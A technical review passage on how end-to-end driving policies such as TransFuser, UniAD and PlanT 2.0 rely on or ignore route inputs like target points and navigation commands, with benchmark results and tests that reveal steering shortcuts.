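As an example, take a two-lane road that bends to the left, with traffic driving on the right and lanes 3.5 m wide. The centre of the car's lane follows a circle with a radius R of 30 m, and the target point is a distance L further along the lane. Halfway to the point, the straight line is

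R × (1 − cos(L / 2R))

from the centre of the lane, with the angle in radians. This is roughly L²/8R, so doubling the distance to the target point makes the error about four times as large.

| Distance to target point (L) | Direction of the point | Largest distance from lane centre | Position of the car's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5° to the left | 0.1 m | In its lane |
| 10 m | 10° to the left | 0.4 m | In its lane |
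| 20 m | 19° to the left | 1.7 m | Almost on the centre marking |
| 30 m | 29° to the left | 3.7 m | Middle of the opposing lane |
| 50 m | 48° to the left | 9.8 m | Off the road, inside the bend |

When target points are 30 m apart, the average spacing, a car that drives straight at the next one crosses the lane marking after about 4 m and stays in the opposing lane for the next 20 m. At 8 m/s, the expert's normal speed in the recordings, the car is in the opposing lane for 2.6 seconds.

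The table is for a policy that ignores the road completely. A policy that gave equal weight to the straight line and the lane would be 1.8 m off centre in the 30 m case, which is still on the marking, and 0.2 m off in the 10 m case. The same shortcut can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on where the next target point is.

Jaeger and colleagues show this happening at night in a town withheld from training. TransFuser and TCP both planned paths that angled towards a target point beyond a turn, and drove into the opposing lane. At a right turn, where the inside of the corner is the roadside, both planned paths that left the road.

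As a side task, TransFuser also predicts a top-down map of the road. In the night-time example this map was quite accurate, so poor perception doesn't explain the error. The network had the information about the turn, but the planned path didn't follow it. Jaeger and colleagues suspected the step that compresses the scene before planning, and replacing it reduced the problem.

The recordings do include bends with distant target points, where the expert followed the road, so training somewhat discourages cutting corners. This may be why the examples come from an unfamiliar town in the dark, where the policy was less able to apply what it had learned about roads.

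Jaeger and colleagues give examples of the policies cutting corners but no count, so it isn't clear how often this happens. In the withheld towns, TransFuser with target points hit static objects, such as poles, 1.04 times per kilometre. Such objects stood only outside the lanes in these tests, so the car left its lane at least about once per kilometre, even though it recorded zero route deviations. Some of these collisions probably had causes other than cutting corners.

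### Policies described as map-free

Researchers often call policies like TransFuser map-free because they don't receive a high-definition map, which records the exact position of every lane. But placing each target point in the centre of the correct lane requires such a map. Jaeger and colleagues call the habit of steering at these points a "map shortcut" on their poster for the 2023 paper, because the policy relies on the map through the target points.

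Some later work distinguishes policies by the type of route input they use. *ORION* (2025) presents an end-to-end policy built around a language model and calls it fully map-free because its only route input is navigation commands. Its Bench2Drive comparison lists each policy's type of route input. ORION scored 77.74, while the best policy with target points scored 64.22, so a policy can now do well on this benchmark without target points. However, Bench2Drive's routes are short, which leaves little distance for steering errors to build up.

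A policy that receives only commands may still benefit from target points on Bench2Drive, because the benchmark's default controller, which turns a planned path into steering, sometimes steers at the target point instead. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this feature, UniAD's driving score on ten routes fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. *ORION* lists both as policies that use only commands. UniAD's ability to stay on its route therefore came largely from map information that the network never received. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues don't report this test for ORION.

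On a real road, the target points would be less accurate than in CARLA, where the map is exact. The car also needs to know its own position to work out where a point lies relative to the car. CARLA's simulated satellite positioning is off by about 0.7 m on average. Jaeger and colleagues reduced this error to less than 0.1 m with a filter that combines the signal with a model of how the car moves. Without the filter, a sideways error of 0.7 m would use up almost all of the car's 0.75 m margin.

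An error in the car's estimate of its own heading shifts the apparent position of distant target points more than near ones. If the estimate is off by one degree, a target point 30 m ahead appears half a metre to one side of its true position. At 200 m, the error is 3.5 m, or one full lane. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Leaderboard 2.0 raised the maximum distance between target points from 50 m to 200 m. When the points are farther apart, a policy with the shortcut gets fewer corrections, and the next point is more often beyond a bend.

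Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that accurate target points may not be available outside the simulator, but they don't measure how much worse their policies drive when the points are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues later observed that, in clear weather and light traffic, a newer version of TransFuser steered hard at target points badly placed in the next lane and ignored the hazards around it. It did the same when a target point was inside an obstacle. On a real road, an outdated map could also misplace target points, for example in a lane closed for roadworks.

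## Changing how target points enter an imitation policy

When TransFuser cut a bend at night and drove into the opposing lane, its predicted map showed the bend correctly, but the part of the network that planned the path made little use of that information. The Tübingen group has since redesigned that part, in 2023 and again in 2025. Both redesigns keep the target point as an input but change how the network combines it with the scene.

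### Keeping track of where things are

TransFuser converts its camera and lidar data into a top-down grid of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe one patch of ground. The original network averaged each feature over all 64 cells before planning the path. If a feature is 1 in cells with road and 0 elsewhere, and road covers 16 cells, the average is 0.25 whether the road bends left or right.

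Averaging the features makes position hard to use, although earlier layers can partly compensate by learning separate features for road on the left and road on the right. The target point enters after the averaging, as exact coordinates. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that this difference was why the path followed the target point instead of the road.

A transformer decoder replaced the averaging. It keeps the cells separate and labels each with its position. The decoder has a learned vector, called a query, for each point of the future path. For each query, it uses attention to weight the cells, then sums their weighted features. The query for a point 10 m ahead can therefore draw mostly on the cells that show the road there.

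Jaeger and colleagues then added the shifted and rotated camera images that had barely helped the command version. They again trained each version three times and tested it in the same two withheld towns.

| Version of TransFuser | Collisions with static objects per km | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.04 | 84 ± 7 | 39 ± 9 |
| Decoder instead of averaging | 0.55 | 93 ± 3 | 43 ± 6 |
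| Decoder and shifted images | 0.10 | 90 ± 4 | 49 ± 8 |

The driving scores are weak evidence because the decoder's gain of 4 points is less than one standard error, and the 10-point gain from both changes is about 1.4 standard errors. The decoder's gain in route completion is about two standard errors.

The collision results are more convincing, although Jaeger and colleagues report no spread for them. The car could hit such objects only by leaving its lane. These collisions fell by half with the decoder and by another factor of five with the shifted images. Jaeger and colleagues also show the decoder version following the road in a scene where the averaging version cut the corner.

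Shifted images don't remove every shortcut of this kind. Gerstenecker and colleagues also trained PlanT 2.0 with shifted and rotated positions. This made the model rely less on the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear, but large angles still raised the planned speed.

Further changes to the output, training schedule and amount of data turned the new design into TransFuser++. It scored 69 on the original Longest6 benchmark, compared with 47 for TransFuser, and had zero route deviations per kilometre. The zero deviation rate suggests that it still used target points to return to its route.

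### A target point that arrives last

Nguyen and colleagues started from a later version of TransFuser++, which they call TransFuser v5. It already had the transformer decoder, but two failures remained common. When the next target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke up into disjointed points. The car also steered hard toward target points in the adjacent lane, regardless of traffic.

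Both failures occurred even in easy conditions, so poor perception was an unlikely cause. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that better scene features were not enough. They blamed the failures on how late the target point enters the network and how little information a single point contains about the route.

In TransFuser v5, the decoder's output passes through one more component, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which produces the path one point at a time. It keeps a running state h, a list of 64 numbers, and updates it at each path point t:

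h_t = (1 − z_t) × n_t + z_t × h_{t−1}

Here n_t is a proposed new state computed from the decoder's output and the previous state, and z_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous state remains. The network converts each state into a short step, and the path is the running total of these steps. The starting state, h_0, is the target point after one linear layer.

This formula may explain why distant target points are so disruptive. The proposal n_t always lies between −1 and 1, but h_0 grows with the distance to the target point. If one number in h_0 is 2 for a target point 20 m away, it is about 20 for a point 200 m away. With z at 0.5, the farther point then contributes about 10 to the first state, and the scene at most 0.5. The network could learn to keep z low, but this would do little to reduce the training loss, since the path in the recordings nearly always leads to the target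 point.

The GRU is also much smaller than the decoder before it, with one layer of 64 units compared with six layers of 256. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this bottleneck favours the signal that is already stronger, the target point.

Another problem is that TransFuser v5 uses the GRU only for the path, so it chooses its speed without the target point. Speed and steering still match when the car is on the route, as it is in all the training data, but off the route the car may turn sharply towards the target point at a speed suited to driving straight.

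As for the second cause, suppose the only target point is 30 m ahead and one lane to the left. The route may change lanes there, or the car may have drifted one lane to the right of a straight route. The single point also doesn't show whether the route crosses another lane soon afterwards. In all these cases, steering toward the point is a simple rule that usually works.

### Removing the recurrent unit

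For TransFuser v6, Nguyen and colleagues removed the GRU and used a linear layer to turn each query directly into a step of the path. They made the target point a token that the queries can attend to alongside the grid cells. They rescaled its coordinates to between −1 and 1, so a distant point no longer produces a huge input.

This design already had some support. Gerstenecker and colleagues had compared nine combinations of output format and output network for PlanT 2.0 and found that linear layers generally did better than GRUs.

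Nguyen and colleagues improved the training data before testing the change. Their new expert, LEAD, ignores road users that the policy's cameras can't see and slows down in poor visibility. Training on its driving raised TransFuser v5's score on Longest6 v2 from 22.51 to 34.05. All versions below use the LEAD data. The infraction counts come from Nguyen's (2025) master's thesis on the same project, *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation*.

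| | GRU, one target point | No GRU, one target point | No GRU, three target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest6 v2** | | | |
| Driving score | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 42.13 ± 0.75 |
| Route completion | 62.7 ± 11.4 | 76.8 ± 6.9 | 62.9 ± 2.1 |
| Vehicle collisions | 95 | 120 | 77 |
| Collisions with static objects | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Car stuck | 34 | 6 | 2 |
| Route deviations | 14 | 34 | 60 |
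| **Bench2Drive** | | | |
| Driving score | 84.94 ± 0.50 | 87.26 ± 0.47 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |
| Vehicle collisions | 134 | 121 | 91 |
| Route deviations | 5 | 37 | 22 |

Removing the GRU raised the driving score by 6.65 points on Longest6 v2 and 2.32 on Bench2Drive. With three training runs per version, these gains are about 3.6 and 5.9 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and another table in Nguyen's thesis lists different spreads for the same Longest6 v2 averages. With those spreads, the Longest6 v2 gain is still about three standard errors.

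On Longest6 v2, the whole gain came from higher route completion. Driving score divided by route completion, a rough estimate of the penalty factor, was 0.54 with the GRU and 0.53 without it. The car got stuck far less often, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' observation that the new version planned coherent paths on several routes where distant target points had made the old version fail. They also found the new version less sensitive to the exact position of the target point.

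The test doesn't show which part of the redesign helped most, because the same step removed the GRU, turned the target point into a token and rescaled its coordinates. According to the thesis, that step also split the car's speed and the navigation command into separate tokens. Rescaling alone might have fixed many of the incoherent paths.

### Three target points instead of one

Adding a second target point had not helped in earlier work. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) gave TransFuser++ the next two target points, and it scored 82 on 400 short routes, compared with 85 for one point. Their network still had the GRU, so the second point entered through the same late stage.

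Nguyen and colleagues supplied the policy with three target points: the one the car had just passed, the current one, and the next. At first this didn't help either. The software replaced the current point once the car came within 7.5 m of it, so that point was nearly always far enough ahead to show the direction by itself, and the policy could do well in training without the other two.

They therefore reduced the distance to 3 m in the training data. If target points are 30 m apart, the current point is then 3 to 7.5 m away for about 15% of the route. A point that close gives almost no information about the road beyond it, so the policy has to use the next point. As with the route mask, the policy learned to use an input only when the easier one was no longer enough.

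On Bench2Drive, the extra target points raised the driving score by 2.03, or about 5.4 standard errors, and reduced vehicle collisions by a quarter. On Longest6 v2, the score rose by 1.43, which is less than one standard error. Collisions also fell there, and the penalty factor rose from 0.53 to 0.67, but route completion fell by 14 percentage points, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

Shorter drives also leave less time to crash. If the 36 routes average 1.5 km, there are roughly 0.94 vehicle collisions per kilometre with the GRU, 0.96 without it, and 0.76 with three points. So removing the GRU didn't make collisions with other cars rarer per kilometre, but the extra points probably did. This is consistent with the extra points reducing the fixation on the next lane, but Nguyen and colleagues don't count those cases separately.

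### The car no longer snaps back

Both changes caused more wrong turns on Longest6 v2, much as hiding the route between intersections did for CaRL. The 60 deviations with three target points must be the total for all three trained models, because each deviation ends a drive and there are only 36 routes. Deviations therefore ended 60 of 108 drives (56%), compared with 13% with the GRU.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the rise to the weaker target-point bias, which means the new policy no longer steers aggressively back to its route after an error. In the thesis, Nguyen describes cars that failed to return even when the target points clearly showed where the route was. During training, the policy had learned no other way to recover.

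Nguyen considers this an inherent trade-off for imitation policies, but later results cast doubt on that. One version of TransFuser v6, with three target points and no GRU, completed 99% of Longest6 v2 after it was trained on more data and the controller that turns its path into steering was retuned. So a policy can lose much of the bias and still stay on its route, at least in towns it has trained in.

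As part of the retuning, the software began replacing any next-but-one target point more than 50 m away with a copy of the current point, because such distant points had destabilised the car. Some of the earlier wrong turns may therefore have come from the extra points.

The loss of recovery may matter more in an unfamiliar town. Nguyen and colleagues tested TransFuser v5 and v6 on 20 routes in Town 13, which average 12.4 km. When that town was withheld from training, v6 completed 39.7% of the distance and v5 completed 50.2%. When both were trained on it, v6 completed 71.8% and v5 completed 68.5%. A policy that steers at target points can keep going on roads it perceives poorly, which would explain this pattern. But v5 and v6 also differ in their sensors and data. V6 also committed fewer infractions for the distance it drove.

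Some of the deviations are missed highway exits, particularly exits that require several lane changes. Nguyen argues that missing an exit is often safer than forcing a late lane change, and that ending the drive is too harsh a penalty. Nguyen proposes instead to deduct points, put the car back on its route and continue, with a limited number of resets per kilometre. Under that rule, the redesign would probably have shown a larger gain on Longest6 v2.

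### How much of the final score comes from the route input

The final TransFuser v6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. The thesis lists the steps from the three-point version to the final one, though its final scores differ slightly from these.

| Version | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three target points | 89.29 | 42.13 |
| Radar added | 90.01 | 42.60 |
| More training data, smaller image network | 94.01 | 50.01 |
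| Controller retuned | 94.72 | 57.74 |
| Cameras on all sides | 95.04 | 54.16 |
| Front cameras only, larger image network | 95.28 | 62.92 |

The policy scores roughly 40 points higher on Longest6 v2 than TransFuser v5, and the two changes to the route input account for about 8 of those points. The new expert added 11.5, and most of the rest came after the training data grew from 40 to 73 hours of driving. On Bench2Drive, the route input changes account for 4.4 of the roughly 12 points gained.

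The score of 95 also overstates how close TransFuser v6 is to perfect driving. The LEAD expert scores only slightly higher, at 96.8, but it completes 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without any infraction, compared with 86.8% for TransFuser v6. On these short routes, an error near the end barely lowers the driving score.

### Policies that ignore the route signal

Researchers have found the opposite problem, too little reliance on the route input, in policies tested on recorded real drives. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a policy plans four seconds of driving from a recording, and other cars don't react to the plan. The policy usually receives a navigation command. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TransFuser scored 84.0 with the correct command, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with a random one.

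Hua and colleagues conclude that such policies fail to use navigation information. NAVSIM's scoring may partly explain this result. It multiplies factors for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average, in which progress along the route counts for 5/12. A plan that heads the wrong way still earns partial credit for progress, so the error may lower the score only slightly. The command did affect some plans. At a roundabout where the driver had gone left, the command to turn right produced a path against the traffic.

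Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, directly tested whether driving policies follow navigation commands. For 14,918 intersection scenes from NAVSIM, they identified every direction the map allowed and checked whether the planned path ended on the commanded road. Hydra-MDP, which scores thousands of fixed candidate paths and picks the best, ended on the correct road for 69.6% of commands.

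This average includes the command that the human driver followed. The test scenes have about 2.3 possible directions each, so a policy that always copied the human's direction would reach 43%. If Hydra-MDP followed nearly all of the original commands, it followed only about half of the alternatives.

Wu and colleagues trace this to the training data, where each scene appears with a single command. The car's lane and speed often indicate the direction, so the policy can learn to drive without the command, just as CaRL could learn to drive without the lane markings. The policy neglects the input that is harder to use, and a one-word command is a weaker signal than a coordinate to steer at.

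The NaviHydra policy uses the command to rescale the scene features before it scores the candidate paths. It also learns to predict whether each candidate ends on the commanded road. Its extra training data pairs the same scenes with the other possible commands.

| Policy | Extra commands in training | Commands followed | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | No | 67.5% | 83.4 |
| TransFuser | Yes | 81.5% | 72.6 |
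| Hydra-MDP | No | 69.6% | 91.4 |
| Hydra-MDP | Yes | 74.8% | 88.3 |
| NaviHydra | No | 73.9% | 91.4 |
| NaviHydra | Yes | 87.6% | 88.0 |

The extra data helped every policy follow commands, but it helped NaviHydra far more than Hydra-MDP. NaviHydra followed only 64.8% of commands when Wu and colleagues left out the training signal for ending on the commanded road, so its ability to follow commands depends on its design as well as its data.

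However, this lowered all three policies' scores for safety, progress and comfort, and TransFuser lost almost 11 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of turning, which leaves less room for error than driving straight. That is plausible, since a policy that ignores a command to turn also avoids the risks of the turn.

Their measure of how well the policy follows the route accepts any lane of the commanded road, like nuPlan's roadblocks, so it rewards going in the right direction without encouraging the policy to copy one particular lane.

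A policy that obeyed every command would also be dangerous, because commands can conflict with the traffic. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) includes tests in which the command or target point is unsafe in the current scene, as could happen if the route required a lane change while another car was alongside.

### How dense the route signal should be

Hua and colleagues also tried replacing the command with a short path along the centre of the road, with added noise to imitate positioning errors. All versions covered the next 40 m.

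| Route input | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| Command | 86.1 |
| Two points, 20 m apart | 86.4 |
| Four points, 10 m apart | 87.7 |
| Eight points, 5 m apart | 87.2 |

They suggest that eight points constrain the policy too much when it needs to go around an obstacle. This explanation is a guess, because the difference is only half a point and they report no spread. Their results on Bench2Drive offer some support, although the two policies compared differ in many other ways. Overtaking requires the car to leave its path, and their policy completed only 11.1% of the overtaking routes without an infraction, compared with 24.4% for VAD. On the merging routes, it completed 33.8%, compared with 8.1% for VAD.

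With four target points as input, adding text directions like those of a phone's navigation app raised the score from 87.7 to 88.2. The directions describe the current manoeuvre, its distance and the next manoeuvre, much like the early notice that might help CaRL with highway exits. A four-second plan is too short to show whether they would help there. Hua and colleagues also computed each manoeuvre's duration from the car's recorded future, so the text revealed part of what the policy was meant to predict.

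*DriveZero* (2026) uses two goal points, one near and one far. In training, the points come from the recorded drive, but the software moves half of them onto the nearest lane. The policy therefore can't rely on a goal point to show exactly where the driver went.

Target points should have the same spacing in training and testing. On Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that target points were about ten times as far away in the tests as in the training recordings, and jumped by tens of metres. They changed the test software to match the recordings, without retraining any policy. With the controller's steering override switched off, UniAD's driving score on ten routes rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

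If both policies use only commands, the gain must come from the commands, which shift along with the target points. With the old spacing, a car could receive the command to turn right too early, begin to turn, and then receive the command to go straight once it reached the junction.

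## Tests that show which input a policy steers by

The test routes in a benchmark run along lane centres, as the training routes did, so the score can't show whether a policy finds its lane from the road or from the route input.

Flawless driving doesn't show which input a policy steers by. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, trained an imitation policy on eight recorded CARLA drives. Its bird's-eye-view image had channels for the route, the road surface, the lane boundaries and the traffic lights. The policy completed all ten routes in its training town without an infraction, but it could have steered by the route, the road surface or the lane boundaries. Researchers have to make these inputs conflict or remove one of them to find out which the policy uses. Jaeger and colleagues made them conflict by forcing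 imitation policies out of their lane.

### A driver that sees only the route

A simple first check is to score a driver that has no view of the road. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested one that steered only toward the target point. It scored 48.57 on ten Bench2Drive routes, within five points of UniAD and VAD.

A score only slightly higher than the blind driver's is poor evidence that a policy steers by the road. A much higher score doesn't prove it either, since the policy may use its cameras only to decide when to brake. The rule-based PDM-Lite scored 96.59 across all 220 routes in the same study, even though it follows the A* route except where a special rule takes it around a hazard.

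A more informative comparison would keep the policy's speed but take the steering from the route. If the score barely changed, the policy's steering would have contributed little to it. Bench2Drive's software came close to making this swap by accident.

### When the controller does the steering

Bench2Drive's default controller turns a planned path into steering by computing two angles, one towards a point about 4 m along the path and one towards the route's target point. It steers towards the target point whenever the angle to it is smaller, or when the car is tracking its path badly. The rule was meant to reduce wobbling on straight roads and to help with sudden turn commands.

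Suppose a van blocks the lane and the policy plans a path 20 degrees to the left, while the target point is 2 degrees to the left. The controller uses the 2-degree angle, and the car drives toward the van. The same rule helps a policy that steers badly. If its path points 6 degrees off the road and the target point is straight ahead, the car stays in its lane. In both cases, the test no longer measures the policy's own steering.

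Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this rule off, then also matched the target distances to the training data, where 90% were between 4.06 and 6.60 m. In the original tests, the software had thinned the route to a few widely spaced points. The median target distance was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD, and UniAD's target point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames.

Their replacement keeps the dense route and supplies the first point at least 4.06 m ahead. This reduced the medians to 6.28 m for UniAD and 6.09 m for VAD. The table also includes the published full-benchmark scores listed by Hua and colleagues.

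| Test | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ten routes, default software | 53.42 | 52.37 |
| Ten routes, steering rule off | 19.76 | 52.49 |
| Ten routes, steering rule off and target distance aligned | 26.06 | 59.32 |
| All 220 routes, default software (published) | 45.81 | 42.35 |
| All 220 routes, both changes | 37.58 | 46.18 |

With the rule off, UniAD completed none of the ten routes without an infraction, while VAD's score hardly changed. VAD's network could have learned a shortcut anyway, because it still receives navigation commands.

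The ten-route results probably exaggerate the effect. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report no spread for them, and each route accounts for 10 percentage points of the success rate. With both changes, UniAD lost 27 points on the ten routes but 8 on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark comparison also mixes runs by different teams. VAD gained on both sets and overtook UniAD on the full benchmark.

The alignment was also incomplete. VAD's target point was behind the car in 12.7% of frames, up from 0.6%, because the car had left its intended path and the route ran back behind it.

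The steering rule can only affect policies that use Bench2Drive's default controller. Of the eight policies that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD use it. The researchers didn't check whether the other six also had mismatched target distances.

### Moving obstacles and turning the car

A perturbation test changes one part of the scene and keeps the rest fixed. PlanT 2.0 suits this test well because it receives vehicles and obstacles as a list of boxes, which researchers can edit one at a time. Gerstenecker and colleagues made such edits and examined the path and speed the policy planned.

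In one scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane. When the site was moved to the opposite lane, the policy still planned to swerve as if the site were in its own lane. It also changed its path for a site beside the road. When the cones were removed but the warning sign was left in the lane, the policy didn't react. It had apparently learned to swerve for cones, wherever they were.

They also moved the car closer to an obstacle. The policy should have planned a steeper lane change, but its path stayed much the same and ran into the obstacle. The expert in the training data had nearly always changed lanes along the same curve, so the policy had memorised the curve's shape.

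The rotated car's planned speed jumped despite oncoming traffic, which shows that the policy tends to finish a manoeuvre once it has begun. A test with a parked car pulling out gave a similar result. As the researchers moved PlanT 2.0's car closer, the planned speed fell, as it should. But within 6 m of the parked car, the policy planned to drive straight into it at 36 km/h. The expert had always braked earlier, so the training data contained no such late encounters.

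PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as an input and seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a crossing pedestrian, as it would if the policy were planning for a faster car with a longer braking distance.

These shortcuts differ from steering by the route. In the construction and overtaking scenes, they affect when and how the car leaves its route. A policy that only followed its route would have correctly stayed in its lane when the construction site was moved. The researchers show only a few examples of most of these failures, and the rotation test covers four scenes, so it is unclear how often such errors occur in normal driving.

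PlanT 2.0 may still have a route shortcut. It receives its route as 20 points spaced 1 m apart, and its planned path also consists of 20 evenly spaced points. On a clear road, it could plan a reasonable path by copying the route points almost exactly. Gerstenecker and colleagues didn't test this by moving the route points.

### Removing an input

The PlanT 2.0 paper reports results for versions of the policy trained without its road map, a top-down image of the road surface and the solid and broken lane markings. These versions scored 93.3 ± 3.3 on Bench2Drive, compared with 92.4 ± 1.7 for versions trained with the map. With three training runs each, the difference is less than half a standard error. A policy that receives a dense route evidently doesn't need lane markings to do well on this benchmark.

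Özsüer and colleagues had found the same for Roach's training method, so the result holds for both imitation and reinforcement learning. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that a policy can solve many CARLA scenarios without perceiving its surroundings. They kept the map anyway because they doubted that a policy could handle realistic traffic without it.

Both groups trained new policies without the lane markings, which shows whether a policy needs them. To find out whether the original policy uses them, researchers have to blank that input without retraining the policy.

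An older experiment shows another problem with removal tests. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train policies to change lanes on highways and drive through roundabouts among cars that followed recorded real traffic. The bird's-eye-view (BEV) image had five channels: road, lanes, centrelines, other vehicles and the policy's own car. The policies received navigation commands but no route mask.

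| Input | Success on highways | Success at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| All five channels | 0.787 ± 0.029 | 0.862 ± 0.037 |
| No centrelines | 0.782 ± 0.016 | 0.833 ± 0.029 |

Removing the centrelines made little difference, and the gap at roundabouts is only about one standard error. This doesn't show that lane geometry is unimportant, because the lane channel was still there and contains much of the same information. A useful removal test has to remove every input that could replace the missing one, or at least account for those that remain.

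Osiński and colleagues also trained a policy that could see only what was ahead of its car. It succeeded about as often as the one without centrelines, although it couldn't detect traffic behind it. Recordings showed that it changed lanes immediately, moved back if the new lane was busy, and occasionally crashed into a car it couldn't see. The success rate alone wouldn't have revealed this behaviour.

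Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how policies drive without a route signal in *LaWanle*. They collected 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that rebuild recorded drives as realistic 3D scenes. One policy they tested, garage, normally receives target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. Its developers had also released a version from an earlier training stage that had never received target points.

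| Simulator | Turns passed with target points | Turns passed without | Left the road with target points | Left the road without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 54.2% | 46.9% | 17% | 6% |
| Odyssey | 40.6% | 21.5% | 26% | 15% |
| HUGSIM | 51.3% | 22.7% | 22% | 15% |

The version without target points passed fewer turns but also left the road less often. It mostly failed by driving straight, taking the wrong turn or never reaching the junction. This suggests that garage uses its distant target points mainly to choose a direction, unlike TransFuser, which used much closer ones to correct its position. The comparison is imperfect because the versions with and without target points were trained differently, and a car that misses its turn has less opportunity to leave the road mid-turn.

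### Making an input less accurate

Replacing a true map with a predicted one is a gentler way to test how much a policy depends on the map. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* did this with an imitation policy trained on true channels for the road, the route and the lane boundaries. In the tests, which included no other traffic, networks predicted all three channels from camera images and a sparse route map.

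The policy completed all ten test drives with the true channels, but only one of 50 with channels predicted by five different networks. All three predicted channels were wrong at the same time, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the route.

Individual locations give better clues about which input a policy steers by. At one curve, a network's predicted lane boundaries had an overlap of only 0.053 with the true ones, but its predicted route had an overlap of 0.669, and the car made it around the curve. At the left turn that two cars missed, the route overlap was 0.156 or below.

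This pattern fits a policy that steers mainly by the route. However, boundaries are thin lines, so an error of a pixel or two can leave them with almost no overlap even when they are still useful. The road channel was also available at the curve. A cleaner test would replace one channel at a time and keep the other two accurate. This wouldn't require new training.

### Giving the policy a wrong route

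Shifting the route directly tests whether a policy steers by it, because the road and the route then point to different places. Gao and colleagues ran this test on their own policy, which drives using a front camera and a route. They built it from the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and trained it to handle turns.

To help it recover from errors, the policy was trained further on recovery data, in which the car was pushed out of position at junctions and the training target was the path back to its lane. The route input in this data was accurate, so it always showed where the car should return.

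The extra training worked for the errors it covered. The new version drove 23 of 27 turns without incident after a push, compared with 14 for a control trained for just as long without the recovery data. But the new version also relied more on the route. When Gao and colleagues shifted the route sideways by 1.75 m, its planned position two seconds ahead moved by 0.67 m (38% of the shift), compared with 0.30 m (17%) for the control.

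This extra reliance made driving worse when the route was inaccurate. Odyssey supplies a coarse route that can run metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy had driven cleanly, the version with recovery training drove only two cleanly, but it drove 11 cleanly when Gao and colleagues gave it an accurate route. They changed only the route, so this is strong evidence that the route caused the failures, though it comes from one training run and a small set of turns.

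Training with unreliable routes reduced the policy's dependence on the route input, as it had for Haro and colleagues' walking robot. Gao and colleagues added recovery data in which two thirds of the drives had a displaced route, but the training target still led to the true lane. When the route was shifted, the retrained policy moved only 18% as far as the route did. It still handled 21 of the 27 pushes, and it drove six of the 12 Odyssey turns cleanly, up from two.

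But across the full set of turns, it did no better than a control trained for just as long without the new data. Training on displaced routes can therefore make a policy less dependent on its route without improving its driving overall.

### When a wrong command has no effect

Giving a policy the wrong route can also reveal that it ignores the route input. WA-JEPA, another camera policy in Gao and colleagues' study, receives commands to turn left, turn right or go straight. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree. The same change moved the end of UniAD's path by about 80 degrees.

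WA-JEPA was trained on driving recordings in which 78% of the turns were already visible in the car's recent movement. When Gao and colleagues changed its command to straight on 300 recorded turns, it still planned the original turn on 279. This policy steers by the scene, but it isn't a good example of reading the road, because it often missed its turn where the road also continued straight ahead.

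A test that gives the policy only the correct command can easily miss this failure. Wu and colleagues' NaviHydra followed only 64.8% of commands in their intersection test when trained without its signal for ending on the commanded road. On NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes, 97.8% of the plans from a version without that signal ended on the correct road. The two tests used different sensors and scenes, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the policy partly neglected the command.

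The effect of a command can also depend on speed. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the DrivoR policy mostly obeyed a changed command below 3 m/s and mostly ignored it at 5 m/s or more. For 110 turns that the policy had missed, they lowered its speed input to 2 m/s without slowing the car. It then turned on 63 of them and passed 33. When they instead raised the speed input by as much as they had lowered it, the policy passed only one. A test at low speed would have suggested that DrivoR follows its command reliably.

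### A test for the route mask

Similar tests could show whether a policy trained with the full route mask steers by it. CaRL's final version wouldn't be suitable because its mask is already blank between intersections. But Jaeger and colleagues trained five smaller policies with CaRL's reward and the full route, and testing these would need no new training. A large policy with the wide view and the full route would have to be trained first.

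The car should start in the middle lane of a straight road with three lanes in its direction, because in an outer lane the policy could steer by the edge of the road instead of the markings. No traffic or intersection should be in view. Each start should put the car 0.5 m off centre, so that researchers can also measure how quickly it returns. They would run every start at several speeds, with the original image and again with one change, and record the car's sideways position for ten seconds. With 100 starts per change, the standard error for the share of starts that lead to a lane change would be at most 5 percentage points.

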